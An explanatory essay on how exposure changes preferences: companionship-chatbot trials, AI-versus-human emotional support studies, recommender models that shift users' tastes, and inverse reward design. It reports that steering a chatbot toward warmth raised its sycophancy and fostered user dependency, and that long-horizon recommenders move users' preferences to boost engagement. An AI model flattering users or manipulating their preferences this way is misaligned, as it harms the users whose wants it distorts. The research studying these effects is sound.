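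Kirk and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. After adjusting for their initial answers, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points. The effect of relationship-seeking was largest at a moderate level, λ = 0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 is not far below that level, at about 0.28.

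In the single-session trial, the difference between versions a month later was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that repetition matters, and they may be right, but the two trials differ in more than the number of sessions. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials, and they asked about future companionship a month after the only conversation in one trial but immediately after the last conversation in the other. A single session might have had an effect that faded within the month, and the effect of twenty sessions might fade too. A follow-up a month after the four-week trial would help to settle this.

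Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting went up or down over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person falls into this last group. If the conversations are also personal, the estimate is one more for every 11 people. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so the groups include people whose feelings barely changed. The chatbot's relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

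Kirk and colleagues infer from the ratings that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use to train chatbots, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run. Their data support this well for engagingness. First-day ratings would have correctly predicted that the warmer versions would still be rated more engaging at session 20, but would have overestimated the gap almost threefold. Collecting ratings later would correct that overestimate, but developers would still have to decide what to do about the people who want the chatbot more as they enjoy it less.

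### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, studied a much shorter exposure, a five-minute text conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they expected from an AI and from a human listener, and said which they would rather talk to. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an AI or another participant, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners were instructed to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

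Most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to talk to one again, rather than from people who talked to an AI and came to prefer it. In the AI group, 358 of 529 people (67.7%) wanted an AI partner before the conversation, and that share rose by only 2.4 points afterwards. In the human group, the share started at 258 of 415 (62.2%) and fell by 16.7 points. The changes within each group may partly reflect the wording of the question, which offered "another participant" beforehand and "a human stranger" afterwards. The difference between the groups doesn't depend on the wording. It grew from 5.5 points to 24.6, so whether people talked to an AI or a human made a difference of about 19 points.

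The initial gap of 5.5 points is partly due to chance, but people were also not assigned to groups quite as randomly as planned. The software switched people to the AI if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes, and the researchers excluded more conversations from the human group for being too short or breaking down. These problems are unlikely to explain a difference this large, especially since it appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and those who had wanted a human.

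Because the choice came right after the conversation, Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. It had 981 participants, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and could tick both a chatbot and a human. Overall, the share who ticked a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who ticked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended heavily on what people had talked about:

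| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with the product can't explain the pattern. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones raised the preference for AI by 11.6 + 1.2 = 12.8 points. But these two groups already differed by 11 points at the start. If the groups were roughly equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. It may reflect who stayed in the study, since the analysis includes fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which helps but can't remove every difference between the groups. They also acknowledge that they measured people's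 stated choices and did not track whom they turned to.

### Did people discover something or change?

Discovery could explain all the results of the five-minute experiments. People who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and also found it less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to a human raised their rating of how non-judgmental humans are by 1.2 points, while their view of human support hardly changed. Beliefs about support and judgment had been the best predictors of whom people initially wanted to talk to. Someone who avoids strangers because they might judge her has a good reason to choose differently after meeting one who doesn't, and her underlying wish for a kind, non-judgmental listener may not have changed.

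Enjoyment also fits this account. Participants who had wanted a human but got an AI didn't enjoy the conversation significantly more than people who talked to a human, yet they became more likely to choose an AI than similar people who got a human. To change their preference, the AI only had to be better than they had expected, not better than a person. Participants who wanted a human and got one, meanwhile, received less support than they had expected.

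Still, a change in beliefs doesn't rule out a change in taste, because the same conversation could cause both. People might also raise their opinion of a partner to justify a new preference. A better test would give another group the information without the experience, for example by letting them read other people's conversations with the AI. If their beliefs changed just as much but their choices changed less, talking to the AI would be doing more than informing people.

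The 28-day trial is harder to explain by discovery alone. Participants could tick both options, so someone who learned that ChatGPT is good with personal problems could have added it without dropping her friends. Yet the share choosing a human fell by 10 points in the personal group. Perhaps some people thought the question asked for their favourite, or had come to expect more patience from human listeners. They may also have come to want human company less, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

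Kirk and colleagues' results come closest to showing preference change. People's distress at losing the chatbot rose while its appeal fell, whereas someone who simply discovers that she enjoys something less than she expected should want it less. But their beliefs had also changed. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend, and scored 4.9 points higher on a measure of belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings. Their distress may therefore have been sadness about leaving a friend they thought could suffer, rather than a craving for another conversation. If the belief is false, that sadness rests on a mistake, and better information might remove it.

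### When exposure prevents discovery

People can also fail to discover what they like, even after a lot of experience. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She learns only from how much she enjoys what a provider offers her, often a bundle of several goods. If a bundle is better or worse than she expected, she has to work out which good was responsible.

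With two goods, the enjoyment of a bundle is u = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each good and β₁ and β₂ are her true tastes. The consumer updates her estimates of β by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + ω × surprise, where ω = Wx / (1 + xᵀWx)

The surprise is the enjoyment she experienced minus the enjoyment she expected. W is the inverse of a matrix Z that records how much of each good she has had and how much she has had the goods together. If she has often had two goods together, W has negative off-diagonal entries. Enjoying one more than expected then lowers her estimate of the other, because it suggests that the first accounted for more of her enjoyment of past bundles.

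Suppose Ruth's true tastes are 0.6 for jazz and 0.4 for ambient music, but she believes the reverse. (The errors of −0.2 and +0.2 are the ones Della Lena and colleagues use in their own example.) So far she has heard each genre once by itself and once in a double-length playlist with both. The table gives her average estimates after one more playlist:

| Next playlist | Average surprise | Estimate for jazz (truly 0.6) | Estimate for ambient (truly 0.4) |
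|---|---|---|---|
| Half jazz, half ambient | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 60% jazz, 40% ambient | +0.04 | 0.409 | 0.602 |
| Jazz only | +0.20 | 0.480 | 0.560 |

She correctly expects the even mix to be worth 0.5, because her two mistakes cancel out. On average she learns nothing from it, so a service that kept playing her even mixes could leave her permanently wrong about both genres. The 60/40 mix pleasantly surprises her, but she gives some of the credit to ambient music, which she already overrates, so only the jazz playlist corrects both errors.

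Della Lena and colleagues prove that offering single goods, each equally often, gives the fastest learning overall. A provider can also slow learning without knowing what the consumer likes or where she is wrong, by choosing bundles that follow the dominant pattern in her past consumption. This pattern is the eigenvector of Z with the largest eigenvalue, which for Ruth is the even mix. They argue that recommenders which favour already popular items slow discovery in this way. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction that speeds learning most, which for Ruth means replacing some of the ambient music in her usual mix with jazz.

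This theory has no experimental evidence, and it assumes that Ruth updates her opinions as a statistician would. But it shows why steady ratings are weak evidence that she has finished discovering her tastes. If the service changed its playlists, her ratings might suddenly shift even though her tastes had never changed. A trial could reduce this ambiguity by first playing people each genre separately until their expectations match their experience, then starting the long exposure. If what they want keeps changing after that, discovery is a much less likely explanation.

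A chatbot's features also come bundled. The steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' chatbot friendlier changed its humour, self-disclosure and claims about its own life all at once. It also made the model more sycophantic, with sycophancy scores rising from 37% to 89% in tests over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. A participant who enjoyed the conversations could not easily tell whether she liked the jokes or the flattery, and a developer reading her ratings couldn't tell either. Varying these features separately would help both of them find out.

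## Estimating preferences from behaviour the system has shaped

Most music services have a log of what they showed Ruth and what she played, but no randomised trial. If ambient music fills more of her home screen in June than in January, she will probably play more of it, whether or not her taste has changed.

### Separating taste from display

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on recommender systems, use a choice rule that keeps taste and display apart. It is the Boltzmann rule with an extra factor for how much of the page each kind of item takes up:

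P(choosing a genre) ∝ (its share of the page) × exp(its utility)

With only two genres, A and B, the odds of choosing B are:

P(B) / P(A) = (share of B / share of A) × exp(utility of B − utility of A)

Suppose B made up 20% of the page in January and got 20% of Ruth's clicks, so the utility gap was zero. By June it gets 60% of her clicks. The odds have risen sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5, but what that says about her taste depends on the June page:

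| B's share of the page in June | Odds of choosing B from display alone | Utility gap needed to explain 60% of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.25 | ln 6 = 1.79 |

Her taste need not have changed if B's share of the page rose as much as its share of clicks. But if the page stayed the same, something else must have caused the whole increase in B's share of clicks.

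The calculation is accurate only if its rule for how the page affects clicks is accurate. A large tile at the top of the screen may attract far more clicks than its share of the page, and a service that merely counts tiles would mistake the effect of size and position for taste. The service can measure the page's effect by randomly showing some listeners a page with 20% B and others a page with 60% B on the same day. The two groups have the same tastes on average, so any difference in their clicks on that first visit comes from the page. To look for a change in taste, the service repeats the 20% page in June for another random sample of visits. If B still gets 20% of the clicks there, average taste has probably not changed. If it gets 60%, the listeners have changed, though the change could be in their knowledge or habits as well as their taste. The random pages should be a small part of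 what anyone sees, because a long run of them would itself be an exposure trial.

### Random variation at Netflix

Recommenders show people what they are likely to enjoy, so comparing viewers who saw a recommendation with viewers who did not will exaggerate its effect. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to correct for this at Netflix, where most of them worked. They fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US users choosing from roughly 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's utility is the match between its characteristics and the viewer's current taste, plus a bonus if the title is recommended. The bonus varies with the title and its place on the homepage.

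They estimated the bonus using the random exploration that Netflix's recommender includes. They assumed that, among viewers who looked alike to the recommender, who saw which title was effectively random. Because that assumption could be wrong, they also ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. When a title becomes less visible, some of its viewers switch to another title and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of what these viewers would do instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did in the experiment.

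Recommending a typical title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance that they watch it, but the viewers who receive a recommendation are not average. Zielnicki and colleagues split the gap in viewing between these viewers and an average person who receives no recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to the recommender picking people who were already likelier to watch the title, 6.8% to the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to the chosen viewers being more responsive than most. Crediting the whole gap to the recommendations would therefore overstate their effect about twofold.

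These are effects on what people choose. The model computes a viewer's taste from her viewing history, which includes whatever earlier recommendations led her to watch. If a year of recommendations has given someone a taste for crime documentaries, the model counts that taste as her own and treats only today's recommendation as an influence. Zielnicki and colleagues also decline to make precise claims about whether the recommendations leave viewers better off.

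### What behaviour can't reveal by itself

Randomised pages show how display affects Ruth's choices, but not how her choices relate to what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

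Suppose Ruth plays ambient music every night. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants exactly what she plays and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite and always picks what she likes least.
- She wants nothing in particular and plays ambient music out of habit.

More data won't help, since each explanation can be extended to cover any new choice she makes. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many theories fit, doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They find that the three above are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of what Ruth does. A believable account, in which she likes some music more than other music and sometimes errs, also has to specify how large each kind of error is and when it occurs. They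 argue that this probably takes a longer program, though they don't claim to have proved it. A version of the believable account that reverses both her preferences and her way of choosing is also about as simple as the original.

All the explanations predict the same clicks, so the choice between them matters only once the service goes beyond predicting Ruth's clicks and acts on her behalf. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would delete her ambient playlists.

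The ambiguity also affects estimates of how preferences change. Under the Boltzmann rule, choices depend on the utility gap multiplied by β, the person's consistency. If Ruth's log-odds of choosing ambient music rise from 0.5 to 1.0 on identical random pages, her preference may have doubled in strength, or it may be unchanged and she may be choosing more consistently.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that people choose rationally apart from random noise, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because many human errors are systematic. Researchers can instead assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, or start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that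 people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

A music service has to make at least two assumptions to infer what Ruth values from what she plays. The first is that her tendency to click on the top tile is part of how she chooses and not something she values, which few people would dispute. The second is that her way of choosing stays the same while her tastes change. This is more doubtful, since a year of autoplay may have made her less inclined to choose at all. Asking her helps, but treating "I wish I hadn't played that" as evidence of a mistake is also an assumption, though a mild one.

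### Learning how preferences move

Carroll and colleagues set out to estimate how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. Their method has five parts.

1. **Hidden preferences.** Each user has preferences u at time t, which nobody observes. They belong to a larger internal state that may also include, for instance, what the user expects the feed to show next. Choosing item x gives an engagement of u · x, which is high when the item matches the preferences.
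2. **An assumed choice rule.** Users choose items by the rule above, with β multiplying the utility.
3. **Learned dynamics.** A neural network reads a user's history of pages and choices and estimates her next preferences. The choice rule converts this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. The network learns how preferences move although no one ever tells it what they are.
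4. **Simulation.** A new recommender selects a page, the network simulates the user's choice, and both go into the history for the next round. Averaging many runs shows where preferences would go. Another network works backwards from later behaviour to a user's initial preferences, so that researchers can ask how she would have developed under a different recommender from the start.
5. **A penalty.** The designer names some "safe" ways for preferences to develop and penalises the recommender for departing from them.

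The penalty compares how much the chosen items are worth under the preferences the recommender has induced with how much they would be worth under the safe ones:

penalty = sum over time of (u · x − u_safe · x)

Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths for users' preferences. On one, users keep their initial preferences, and on the other, they develop the preferences they would have had with a recommender that selects pages at random. Whether a system should serve either set of preferences is a separate question. Adding both penalties to the ordinary objective gives the sum of three scores, which measure engagement under the user's current, initial and random-recommender preferences.

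### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in their tests because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. They used 7,500 of the 10,000 ten-step trajectories for training. A user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting near 130°, and it drifts towards the preferences the user expects the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°. Consistent users produce more engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users' preferences towards 270°. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to contain this incentive and that some real settings will lack it.

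They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the score at the current step, with long-horizon ones:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
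| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training gets the most engagement, 7.49, but it changes users' preferences so much that the items they now choose would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty largely prevents this, but it also cuts engagement by 30%, to 5.28, a larger drop than Carroll and colleagues suggest when they call it slight. The summed score rises from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise those same three terms, so the increase shows that the training worked, not whether the users would be better off.

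Those recommenders were trained on the simulated users' true dynamics, which no company could know. When Carroll and colleagues trained them on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the true summed score, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the recommenders. It ranked the two correctly and estimated the penalised one's score at 15.15, close to the true figure. But it estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than double the true figure, and that is the recommender a designer would most need to be warned about. A likely reason for the overestimate is that the unpenalised recommender takes users to parts of the preference space where the model makes larger errors, and training rewards it for finding them.

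Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with the wrong values of β in its choice rule. The preference estimates were still nearly as good as those computed from the true dynamics, and the wrong rule predicted new choices less accurately, so a developer with real data could notice the problem. This check can't detect every error, because reversing the sign of every preference and of β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Carroll and colleagues accept that different preferences can produce identical choices, but they didn't find this a problem in their simulation, where the choice rule they assumed was right or nearly right.

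### Rival rules for how tastes change

Learning a model of how preferences change takes a lot of varied data, so many researchers write the rules for change by hand. These rules differ even in the direction of change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three effects from psychology. Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they encounter often. Under operant conditioning, they move towards things that turned out better than expected and away from things that turned out worse. Under hedonic adaptation, their satisfaction returns to a baseline after a while. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike.

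If p is a person's preferences and q is the item she has just seen, two of these rules are:

- Mere exposure: new p = p + γ(q − p)
- Biased assimilation: new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

Suppose Ruth's liking for jazz is −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the service plays her ten jazz tracks. With γ and η both set to 0.1, mere exposure predicts her liking will rise to 0.44, while biased assimilation predicts it will fall to −0.89. Operant conditioning could predict a rise or a fall, depending on whether the tracks are better than she expected. Hedonic adaptation predicts she will end up at her baseline whatever the service plays.

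A designer's concerns will depend on which rule they assume. If biased assimilation is right, the service needs to know very little about Ruth. It can play a track she likes only slightly, at 0.2, thirty times, and her liking will rise to 0.96. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics favour recommenders that learn very little about their users and change their preferences instead. If hedonic adaptation is right, the same thirty plays would have no lasting effect.

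Each of the effects that Curmei and colleagues model has some experimental support, but mostly from brief or artificial exposures. In one study they cite, each extra viewing of an invented product raised the rating of its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues say that their formulas need testing on real data before anyone uses them in a real system. They also note that audits of actual recommenders have not found the strong extremism and polarisation that theoretical models tend to predict. Dean and Morgenstern's results are mathematical and use no user data.

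Recent trials could help researchers choose between the rules. In Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial, ratings of the warmer versions fell while ratings of the colder ones rose. Mere exposure would have raised both, and biased assimilation would not have lowered the ratings of a chatbot that people liked. This convergence looks more like adaptation. But people also became more distressed at losing the chatbot, which adaptation does not predict, so liking and wanting may need separate rules.

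The Netflix model also lets taste change with viewing history, and its predictions were consistent with the results of an experiment on real users. That experiment tested which titles people switch to when the page changes, not how their tastes develop under a different recommender. To test that directly, a service would fit a model of preference change to existing logs and record its predictions. It would then randomly assign users to different recommenders for several months, show everyone the same pages afterwards, and compare their choices with the predictions.

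### The random recommender as a no-system baseline

Carroll and colleagues' penalty depends on an estimate of how preferences would develop without interference from the system. Ideally, they say, this would be how a person's preferences evolve when she has access to all the available content and can take it all in. Nobody can observe that, so they use a recommender that selects pages at random instead. This has the advantage of removing the recommender's objective from what people see, but random pages still change people's preferences. In the simulation, users who saw random pages drifted from their starting point towards 80°, the weaker of the two attractors the researchers had built in.

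Where people drift depends on what is in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern show that, under biased assimilation, random recommendations pull a person's preferences towards the dominant direction of the items on offer, provided that she starts reasonably close to it and becomes less impressionable over time. The pull is easy to see in a small example with a fixed step of 0.1. Suppose that 70% of the catalogue is pop and 30% is ambient, and that Ruth starts with a liking of 0.6 for pop and 0.8 for ambient. Before rescaling, each pop track multiplies her liking for pop by 1.1 and each ambient track does the same for ambient. The ratio of the two then develops as follows:

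- At the start: 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75
- After 10 random tracks (7 pop, 3 ambient): 0.75 × 1.1⁴ = 1.10
- After 50 random tracks (35 pop, 15 ambient): 0.75 × 1.1²⁰ = 5.05

A penalty based on this baseline would treat Ruth's conversion from ambient to pop as natural, even though it happened because the service stocks more pop. It would also penalise a recommender for preserving her taste for ambient. Dean and Morgenstern cite a related result by Hązła and colleagues, in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and the population still splits between two opposite poles.

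Using the random recommender also differs from having no recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16%. Some of those viewers would presumably watch something elsewhere, and others would go out. What Ruth would have come to like without her music service depends on how she would have spent the time instead, perhaps listening to the radio or a friend's records, and the service's log doesn't record that. Researchers could pay a random selection of volunteers to stop using the service for a few months, then compare their tastes with everyone else's. This would measure the effect of actually going without the service, but only for a short time, and the volunteers' friends would still pass on its recommendations.

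A volunteer who has already used the service for years presents a further difficulty, because her tastes when she stops are not the ones she started with. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a person's ratings can determine their initial preferences, at least among nearby possibilities, if the rated items cover every dimension of taste. If the service has never played Ruth any jazz, or anything related to it, the researcher can't infer from her ratings what she thought of jazz when she joined. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows the rule by which the person's tastes change and that the ratings contain no noise. Dean and Morgenstern leave the design of a practical method to later work.

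Carroll and colleagues tried this kind of reconstruction in a simulation. Their estimates of how users would have developed under random pages were somewhat less accurate than their other estimates, even though half of the data came from a recommender that showed the random page 80% of the time. Real logs contain far fewer random pages, so reconstructions from them would probably be worse. A service that wants to know how much it has changed its users should therefore compare them with more than one baseline, including their earliest recorded tastes, the tastes of people who see random pages and the tastes of people who have stopped using it. If a shift is large against one baseline but absent against another, its size depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which can't be checked from the log.

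## Inferring a designer's goal from the reward function the designer wrote

A music service has to get its designer's preferences right as well as its listeners'. Someone at Ruth's service wrote the recommender's objective, which is a proxy reward for what that person wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a proxy as evidence about the designer's goal. The proxy is good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind.

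In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. When the robot meets lava on a new map, her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive in. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on Alice's test maps. A robot that knows which maps she used can work out that she might have intended either function.

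### From the proxy to the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it serves her true goal in the environment where she tests it:

P(proxy | goal, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β now measuring how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Suppose she chooses between two proxy reward functions, and the behaviour the first produces is worth one unit more to her than the behaviour the second produces. If β = 1, she writes the first with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731.

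Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability of each goal given the proxy:

P(goal | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × reward of that behaviour under the goal) / Z(goal)

Z(goal) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by this sum keeps a goal from looking like a good explanation of this behaviour merely because it gives every behaviour a high score. The sum takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under each possible proxy. One of the paper's approximations avoids this. It finds the behaviour that the actual proxy produces in training, treats it as β expert demonstrations, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

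The rewards in the paper are weighted sums of features, such as how many cells of each terrain the robot crosses. No route on Alice's training maps crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the calculation. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava after reading her proxy as before.

### Planning for the worst case

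A robot that maximised its average reward over all the goals it considered possible would ignore this uncertainty, because it would be planning with the mean of the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of goals from the posterior and pick the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. In an example with invented numbers, each step costs one point, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes nine steps. The sample contains three possible values for lava:

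| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −15 | −5 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

The direct route is better on average, so the robot takes the detour only if it plans for the worst case. It would then also detour around an unfamiliar pot of gold, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to work better than avoiding everything new.

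Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every score under one goal can change which goal in the sample looks worst. Hadfield-Menell said on an AI risk podcast (Filan, 2021) that his first attempt failed completely for this reason, and that it took him a long time to find out why. The fix is to choose something that must score the same under every sampled goal, and this choice determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the starting position scores zero under every goal, the robot tends to stay put. If the average mix of features from training scores zero instead, the robot tries to reproduce that mix. This second reference point worked best in a preliminary comparison.

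The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava and only lacked a reliable weight for it. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The proxy reward scored the raw measurements in one of these versions and, in the other, the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target.

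Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, and they avoided it reliably in the two simple versions. The pattern was similar with raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

No human designer took part. The researchers picked the proxies at random in the simple versions and chose the underlying scores themselves in the harder ones. The experiment therefore supports the inference and the planning, but it doesn't test whether people write reward functions the way the likelihood assumes.

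### The assumption that the goal stays put

The posterior uses a prior, P(goal), that doesn't depend on the training environment. This assumes that Alice has a goal before she tests anything and that it stays the same while she tests.

One failure of this independence is harmless. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that designers choose test environments partly to convey what matters to them, so even the absence of lava from Alice's maps might be a clue to her goal. The failure is more serious if the environment changes the goal. The prior should then be P(goal | training environment), and someone has to specify whether "goal" means the one Alice had before the tests or the one she had after.

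Designers usually write a reward function, watch what the system does, revise the function and watch again. Hadfield-Menell said that inverse reward design relies on this repeated revision to fit the reward function to the training environment. But each round also exposes the designer to the system's output, and that kind of exposure changed people's answers in the chatbot trials. The process that makes a reward function informative about the designer's goal could therefore also change that goal.

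Filan asked how realistic it is to assume, as a closely related model does, that a person has a single goal she knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell said the goal could be something like the person's welfare, which may well be constant but has a very complicated connection to her behaviour. Or it could be closer to how she feels from day to day, in which case he thought the assumption that it never changes was "just wrong".

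### A designer who changes her mind

This example and its numbers are invented. A designer at Ruth's music service wants listeners either to have long, smooth sessions or to discover unfamiliar music, and the two goals are equally likely at the outset. She spends a week listening to a prototype that plays seamless mixes, and then writes a proxy reward for session length. The probability that she would write this reward is 0.731 if her goal is long, smooth sessions and 0.269 if it is discovery.

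Inverse reward design gives the first goal a posterior of 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269), or 73%.

Now suppose the week of listening had a 30% chance of converting a designer with the second goal to the first, and no effect on one who already held the first. A designer who started with the second goal would then write this proxy with probability 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.408. The posterior for the first goal as her original goal is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.408), or 64%. The full set of possibilities is:

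| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| She wanted long sessions all along | 64% |
| She wanted discovery and the prototype converted her | 19% |
| She still wants discovery and wrote a poor proxy | 17% |

The chance that she wants long sessions now is 64% + 19% = 83%. The standard answer of 73% overestimates the chance that she wanted them at the start and underestimates the chance that she wants them now. It also assigns no probability to the middle row, so it treats a convert's proxy as if it accurately reflected what she wanted all along.

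Worst-case planning gives little protection here because it makes the robot careful about things that were missing from the training environment, such as lava. The prototype changed the designer's view of something she heard all week, and the proxy reward she wrote makes the system more confident about that same thing.

### Using several proxies

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) have the designer write a separate proxy reward function for each training environment. They then multiply the proxies' likelihoods to infer one goal behind them all. They tested this with 30 people who set rewards for a grid world and 60 who set them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, people finished in 51.4% less time than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. The inferred rewards also led to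 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour) in new environments. In follow-up studies, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, so that no single proxy had to balance all five.

Varied environments can rule out many goals that a single environment would leave open. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a related result that watching experts in environments with different dynamics can, under certain conditions, identify their reward function up to a constant. Both methods need the goal to be the same in every environment. Ratner and colleagues ensured this by showing participants the path that a hidden reward function produced and asking them to reproduce that path.

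If the music designer writes all her proxies after the week with the prototype, collecting more of them increases the error. Three independent proxies as strong as the first would raise the standard posterior to 95%, while the correct posterior for her original goal would be 75%. The correct posterior could not exceed 1 / 1.3 = 77% however many proxies she wrote, because a designer who adopted the first goal during that week writes the same proxies as one who held it all along.

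If the designer's goal changes partway through, the early and late proxies will tend to disagree, and the model will treat the disagreement as error. A company could look for drift by giving different designers the environments in different orders, but an order effect could also come from designers getting better at the task. Ratner and colleagues saw strong learning effects in a pilot of the robot-arm study, so they balanced the order of the two methods to allow for them.

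### Asking before exposure, and dating the goal

A more direct fix is to have the designer write a proxy before she hears the prototype. This gives evidence about her original goal without anyone having to know the conversion rate. But a first draft is likely to be rougher. If β is 0.5 for the early proxy instead of 1, a proxy for session length gives the first goal a probability of only 62%, slightly less than the 64% from the later proxy after correcting for conversion. The early proxy is still worth having, because the correction depends on the 30% conversion rate, which nobody would know in practice.

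With proxies from both dates, the system can give the goal a date as well:

P(early goal, late goal | both proxies) ∝ P(early goal) × P(early proxy | early goal) × P(late goal | early goal, what she saw) × P(late proxy | late goal)

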